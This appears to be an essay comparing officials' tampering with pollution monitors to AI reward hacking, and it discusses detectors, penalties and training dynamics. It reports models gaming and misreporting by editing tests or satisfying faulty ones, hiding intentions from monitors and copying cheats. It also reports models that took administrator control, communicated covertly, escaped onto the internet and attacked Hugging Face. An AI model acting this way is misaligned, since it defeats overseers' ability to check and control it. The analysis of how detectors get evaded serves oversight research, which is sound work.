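Some detectors need information that the overseer usually lacks. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) combined six automatic detectors and tested them on 2,156 training episodes that experts had labelled. The detectors caught 81.7% of the reward hacking, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct, while adding less than 5% to the computation. But the detector for gaming compares the agent's reward with its true performance, which a researcher can calculate in a simulated game. An overseer who could calculate true performance on a real task would probably use it as the reward.

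### Replaying a model

Of the tests for pollution monitor tampering, the search for a suspicious shape in the data is the closest to one for AI systems. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) applies such a search to a problem in training from human preferences, where people compare pairs of a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. A model can distort this process if its better answers also carry some bias. The paper demonstrates this with a model trained so that, when a prompt contained the phrase "can you", about half its answers were good and mentioned AI, and the rest were poor and didn't. Judges chose the good answers, the comparisons didn't record why, and training raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 19% to 100%.

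A model that does this gives two distinct kinds of answer to the same prompt, one of which gets higher rewards. To detect this, the researchers took 512 answers to each of 200 prompts, used a language model to convert each answer into a list of numbers, and tested whether the distribution of those numbers had two peaks instead of one. The test flagged 50 prompts for the biased model and two for an ordinary one. The most common pair of words in the flagged prompts was "can you", so the test also helped identify the trigger.

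The test was poor at identifying which prompts triggered the bias, scoring 0.74 with a false positive rate of 56%. If 1% of prompts triggered the bias, fewer than 2% of the prompts it flagged would be real cases, even if it caught all of them. The test is better evidence about a model than about a single prompt. Similarly, a sharp discontinuity in ten years of pollution data is weak evidence about whether a city falsified its figure on a given day.

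A regulator couldn't run this test on an official, because it requires 512 answers to the same question from someone who doesn't remember the earlier ones. A developer can restore a saved copy of a model and run it again in the same situation, or change one detail and see whether its behaviour changes. Repeated runs make rare tampering easier to catch. If a model tampers in 1% of runs in some situation, the chance of seeing it at least once in 300 replays is about 95%. The developer still has to choose the right situation and recognise the tampering, and the model may notice that the situation is a test, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with BrowseComp.

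A developer can also record all of a model's internal activity, though the results for quirky models show that interpreting it is harder. The developer can also produce known examples of tampering on demand. Roger and colleagues suggest training a copy of a model to tamper in a safe environment to collect data for detectors. A ministry can't order a city to block its monitors to create test data, so Turiel and Kaufmann had to test their method on Xinyu and Xinyang, where officials had already been caught tampering.

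When officials tamper with a monitor, investigators have evidence besides its records. In Xi'an they had the masks, the photograph and defendants who could testify about one another. An AI agent that works entirely inside a computer may leave no physical evidence, and the only record of what it did may be a log on the same machine.

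## Punishing detected tampering

Punishing an official caught tampering with a pollution monitor works partly by warning other officials, who may decide that tampering isn't worth the risk. In AI training, the punishment is a low score, which makes the agent less likely to repeat what it just did. The punishment can backfire if the detector misses some kinds of tampering, because training then steers the agent towards those.

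### When tampering pays

Economists usually assume that tampering is worthwhile when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. If a good reading is worth 100 to an official and the chance of discovery is 5%, the penalty must be above 2,000 to deter tampering, since 5% of 2,000 is 100. If better monitoring raised the chance to 20%, a penalty above 500 would be enough. If the overseer also takes back the gain from anyone it catches, the threshold at 5% falls to 1,900.

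People seem to respond more to a higher chance of discovery than to a higher penalty, although doubling either has the same effect in this formula. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026), which applies theories of crime to AI systems, cites work by the criminologist Daniel Nagin showing that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment. The chance in the formula is also the official's own estimate, and someone who feels sure of escaping puts it near zero. A government also can't raise penalties without limit, because the official may not have 2,000 to lose.

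### Tampering as a crime

The Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, makes it a crime to knowingly falsify, tamper with or fail to install a monitoring device that the law requires. According to EPA's *Criminal Provisions of the Clean Air Act*, the penalty is up to two years in prison, a fine or both, and doubles for a second conviction. The word "knowingly" excludes the absent-minded cleaner with the cloth, whose act counts as tampering under Everitt and colleagues' definition.

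Knowingly breaking the terms of an operating permit carries up to five years in prison, while tampering with a monitor to hide the excess pollution carries up to two. Suppose an accurate monitor would certainly expose the permit violation, and tampering cuts the chance of discovery to 5%. Even if a court imposed both maximum terms consecutively, the operator's expected sentence would fall from five years to 5% of seven, or about four months.

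One prosecuted case involved the Berkshire Power Plant in Agawam, Massachusetts. From January 2009 to March 2011, its staff biased the emissions monitor so that it read low, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Western Massachusetts Power Plant Owner and Management Companies Sentenced for Tampering* (2017). With accurate readings, the plant would have had to generate less power or close for repairs, losing revenue either way. The missing-data rule for power plants does not help against false readings like these.

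The plant's owner and the firm that managed it pleaded guilty in 2016. A federal judge fined them a total of $3.25 million and ordered them to pay another $1 million to the American Lung Association to replace polluting wood stoves. The companies also agreed to pay about $3 million to the federal energy regulator for misrepresenting when the plant was available to generate power. If the managers had thought there was a 5% chance of discovery, the $4.25 million from the criminal case would have deterred them only if they expected to gain less than $212,500, which seems a small gain for two years of a power plant's output. The technician who altered the monitor on senior managers' orders received a year's probation, and the operations and maintenance manager received 30 months, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts.

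Until 2017, officials in China who falsified readings usually faced only administrative penalties, according to *China to get tough with environmental data manipulation* (Zou, 2018). China Daily reported that putting cotton in the Xi'an monitors carried no criminal penalty when officials did it. The court still imposed prison terms of 15 to 22 months. According to InforMEA, it relied partly on the judicial interpretation of December 2016, which appeared about nine months after the tampering, so the officials could not have considered it beforehand.

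The Chinese rules now apply to more than officials. The Supreme People's Procuratorate, in *SPC, SPP amend judicial interpretation on handling criminal cases of environmental pollution* (2026), describes changes that took effect on 30 March 2026. A plant under the stricter kind of discharge permit, and its employees, can commit the crime of polluting the environment by falsifying automatic readings while discharging certain pollutants. The amendment added particulate matter and three other kinds of pollutant to the list. If the same act also disrupts a computer information system, the court applies whichever offence carries the heavier punishment, according to a report by China's state broadcaster. Staff of testing firms commit a separate crime if they knowingly issue false certificates and meet a further condition, such as making at least 300,000 yuan from them. Suppliers of software for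 cheating in vehicle emissions tests can also face charges.

China's new Ecological and Environmental Code, in force since 15 August 2026, prohibits "altering monitoring conditions" as well as interfering with sampling, according to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026). This wording seems to cover using a mist cannon beside a station more clearly than the 2016 list did.

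### Have the penalties deterred officials?

Criminal penalties did not stop tampering in Linfen, a city in Shanxi province. Falsifying readings had been a crime for about two months when Zhang Wenqing, the head of the city's environmental bureau, ordered an official to find ways to "beautify" the data. Over the year from April 2017, people tampered with monitors at six of the city's stations more than 100 times. Zou reports that the organisers promised them 3,000 yuan a month, about $460, and gave them masks, hats, helmets and gloves to hide their identity. The tampering in Linfen went on for months after the Xi'an court announced its prison sentences in June 2017.

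Disguises did not hide the abnormal data, which the national monitoring centre noticed in March 2018. In May a court sentenced Zhang and four others to between six months and two years in prison. Another 11 people received four to six months' detention. If each of 100 acts had an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance of getting away with all of them would be about 0.6%. The organisers must have thought the risk was far lower, or not thought about it in these terms.

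The Linfen case can't show that the penalties failed in general, because nobody can count the cities that considered tampering and decided against it. Other evidence suggests that exposure matters more than harsh sentences. After officials in Xinyu sprayed mist around a station in late 2017, the ministry gave those responsible warnings and demerit points that would affect their promotions, and the truck driver lost the job. Caixin reported that the ministry admitted it lacked effective punishments. Yet Turiel and Kaufmann found no excess of suspicious hours there over the following 14 months. The officials may have stopped because they knew the ministry was watching. The audit experiment in Gujarat supports the same conclusion, since plants there cut their emissions although the regulator's penalties for polluters stayed the same.

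Nearly ten years after China made falsification a crime, its environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said in September 2026 that fraud by monitoring agencies remained a serious problem, according to Xinhua. That month, the ministry and four other national bodies promised tougher prosecution but said technical safeguards should come first. Their plan includes AI tools that flag abnormal data, rewards for tip-offs and repeat inspections of firms already punished, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language service.

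### What training does with a penalty

Suppose honest work earns an AI agent 1 point, tampering earns 10, and the developer deducts 20 whenever its detector catches tampering. The detector catches clumsy tampering 95% of the time, so clumsy tampering earns 10 − 0.95 × 20 = −9 on average. It catches careful tampering only 5% of the time, so careful tampering earns 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 9. Training therefore makes careful tampering more common than honest work and clumsy tampering less common.

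An official facing the same numbers might also choose to tamper carefully, but would first have to think of it, and might refuse out of conscience. Training can reinforce careful tampering as long as the agent happens to do it in an occasional run. In the following illustration, the agent starts out honest in 90% of runs, and tampers clumsily in 9% and carefully in 1%. Each round of training multiplies each style's share by e^(0.1 × its average reward), then rescales the shares to total 100%. The detector never flags honest work.

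| Rounds of training | Honest | Clumsy tampering | Careful tampering | Runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| 1 | 94.2% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 88.7% | 0.4% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| 6 | 42.5% | 0.0% | 57.4% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 2.9% | 0.0% | 97.1% | 4.9% |

For the first three rounds, training appears to work. The detector flags 1.0% of runs, down from 8.6%, but the agent tampers slightly more often than it did at the start. By the tenth round, the agent tampers almost every time, and the detector still flags fewer runs than it did before training.

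Unlike a court, a developer can make the penalty as large as it likes. Any penalty above 180 would make the careful style earn less on average than honest work. But a style that the detector catches 1% of the time would need a penalty above 900 for the same effect, and a style it never catches would earn 10 however large the penalty.

Large penalties also punish honest runs when the detector raises false alarms. Suppose the detector flags 5% of honest runs and 5% of careful tampering runs, and the penalty is 2,000. Honest work then earns 1 − 100 = −99 on average, and careful tampering earns 10 − 100 = −90. Tampering stays 9 points ahead at any penalty, because the detector flags both equally often.

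In REALab, an agent trained against a tampering detector learned to tamper undetected in 46% of episodes. Rogero cites work by Qwen's developers in which penalizing specific patterns of cheating reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Rogero also notes that a model trained against a monitor of its written reasoning may hide its intentions and keep cheating.

Bureaucracies can select for hidden tampering in a similar way. If a ministry promotes the officials with the best readings and dismisses only those it catches tampering, the officials who hide their tampering best will tend to rise, even if none of them changes tactics.

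### Warning an agent that someone will check

A language model can read, so a warning might deter it from tampering without any training. Ozer and Nti tested this with 20 small programming tasks. Each task had a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade editing the test file but stated that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. In half the episodes, the agent received a note that a human auditor would review every change to the files. The table gives the share of episodes in which each model cheated, either by editing the tests or by writing code to satisfy the faulty one. Each figure comes from 60 episodes.

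| Model | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

In the preregistered analysis, which covered the first five models, the note's effect was too uncertain to count as a finding after correction for testing several hypotheses. Kimi, which responded most to the note, was added later. DeepSeek and Qwen reasoned about detection much more often with the note, but didn't cheat less. In one such episode, Qwen edited a test, reasoning that "a human auditor should understand that the fix was necessary".

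The note didn't mention a penalty, and it's unclear what a model would have to lose, so this is a fairly weak test of deterrence. The models' answers to hypothetical dilemmas were also a poor guide to their behavior. DeepSeek and Qwen were the most likely to give the risk of being caught as a reason for refusing a shortcut, yet the note barely affected them. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 dilemmas but cheated in 86% of the programming tasks.

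Blaming an agent for honest failure may make things worse. Among the three models that cheated in the registered run, cheating rose from 68% to 86% when the prompt described repeated failures and criticism. A threat to shut the model down had no such effect. The researchers separated the two kinds of pressure only after seeing the results, so the finding needs replication, but it fits the Chinese cases. Li Sen's district had already been criticized for its ranking, and the environmental campaigner Ma Jun told China Daily that pressure from stricter assessments was the main reason for tampering like Linfen's.

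Clearer instructions reduced cheating much more than the auditor did. The researchers added instructions saying that the specification took priority over a test that contradicted it and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. None of the seven models then cheated in 280 episodes, while the five that had cheated before the change had done so in 88% of the matching episodes. Much of the earlier cheating may therefore have come from conflicting instructions, which the Claude models had resolved in favour of the specification without being told. METR's requests not to cheat had been much less effective, perhaps because they didn't offer the agent an acceptable way to fail.

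### Agents that see another agent's cheat rejected

Punishing one official shows the others how tampering is treated, and AI agents that share their work can learn from one another's treatment too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) describes 17 experiments on this with more than 20,000 agents, mostly copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. The tasks again contained a faulty test that only a forbidden trick could pass. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, an agent could open a file showing its teammates' code, usually labeled as accepted or rejected by the system.

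In one experiment, 96% of agents cheated when the file showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Adding a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced this to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat (34%) still cheated.

It is unclear what that 34% should be compared with. The same model cheated in 30 of 68 cases, or 44%, when it worked alone with no example to copy and its instructions said only that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. The audit result is better evidence because the groups differed only in what the file said about the cheat.

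Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copy cheats. An accepted cheat shows that the system tolerates cheating, and any cheat that passes the tests shows how to do it. Rejecting the cheat removes the apparent permission, but other agents can still see the method. A newspaper report of officials going to prison for blocking a sampler with cotton also reveals the method, though officials need less help than agents to think of it.

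A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came early. When the file carried no labels, a message pointing out the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. In a separate experiment, after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests studying whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared file would help, but tested neither idea. The spread isn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

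These agents were not being trained, so the results concern what a finished model infers from its surroundings. Training can spread cheating in a more lasting way.

### Permission instead of punishment

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to Rogero's summary, a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

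Inoculation prompting worked better. During training, the developer tells the model that reward hacking is allowed. The model may still cheat and get the reward, but it is following an instruction, so training doesn't reinforce disobedience. The developer also learns which tasks the model can cheat on.

Telling officials that they may block their monitors would surely lead to more blocked monitors, and officials would still earn bonuses for false readings. A developer can accept the equivalent result because the corrupted score exists only in training, and the main concern is what the model carries over to later work. Rogero cautions that the reasons for the method's success are poorly understood, and that MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend it as one safeguard among several. The method also has gaps, and Rogero cites a warning in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński and colleagues, 2026)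 that common remedies can leave bad behaviour in place but hidden until something in the context triggers it.

### Which detectors to leave out of training

A developer can avoid selecting for careful tampering by keeping the detector out of training and using it only for monitoring. In the earlier illustration, both styles of tampering would then earn the full 10 points. After one round, the detector would flag 18.5% of runs instead of 3.4%, and after ten rounds, 86% instead of 4.9%. This wouldn't improve the agent's behavior, since it would tamper nearly every time, but the developer would know about the tampering.

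Without a penalty, clumsy tampering spreads unchecked, whereas a penalty would have nearly eliminated it within three rounds. Leaving the detector out of the reward therefore makes sense only if the developer stops training when alarms become more frequent, closes the loophole and restarts from an earlier copy of the model. Each restart also makes a later clean result a little less convincing, as with the held-out camera in the vault.

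Scoring flagged runs as 0 instead of penalizing them would still select for careful tampering. Clumsy tampering would average 0.5 points, less than honest work, while careful tampering would average 9.5.

A better compromise is to train on some detectors and hold out others. The safest ones to train on catch every style of tampering equally often. If the developer fully checks a random 25% of runs to see whether the task was done, careful tampering is caught as often as clumsy tampering. The deterrence rule also applies to training. Tampering gains 9 points over honest work, so any penalty above 36 points makes tampering a losing strategy. Moya and colleagues' experiment fits this, since checking a random quarter of the accepted answers worked almost as well as checking them all. The check has to be accurate and out of the agent's reach, and for many tasks it would be expensive.

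Detectors that look for signs of tampering, such as suspicious commands or odd internal activity, are better candidates to hold out of training, because an agent can learn to avoid the signs while still tampering.

The developer's response to an alarm matters as much as which detector raised it. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months in 2026, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It withdrew the models' access and fixed the weaknesses, but continued the training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI had gone back to a copy from before the exploits began, it would have lost at least two months of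 training, but it would also have removed whatever the models had learned in that time about breaking into systems.
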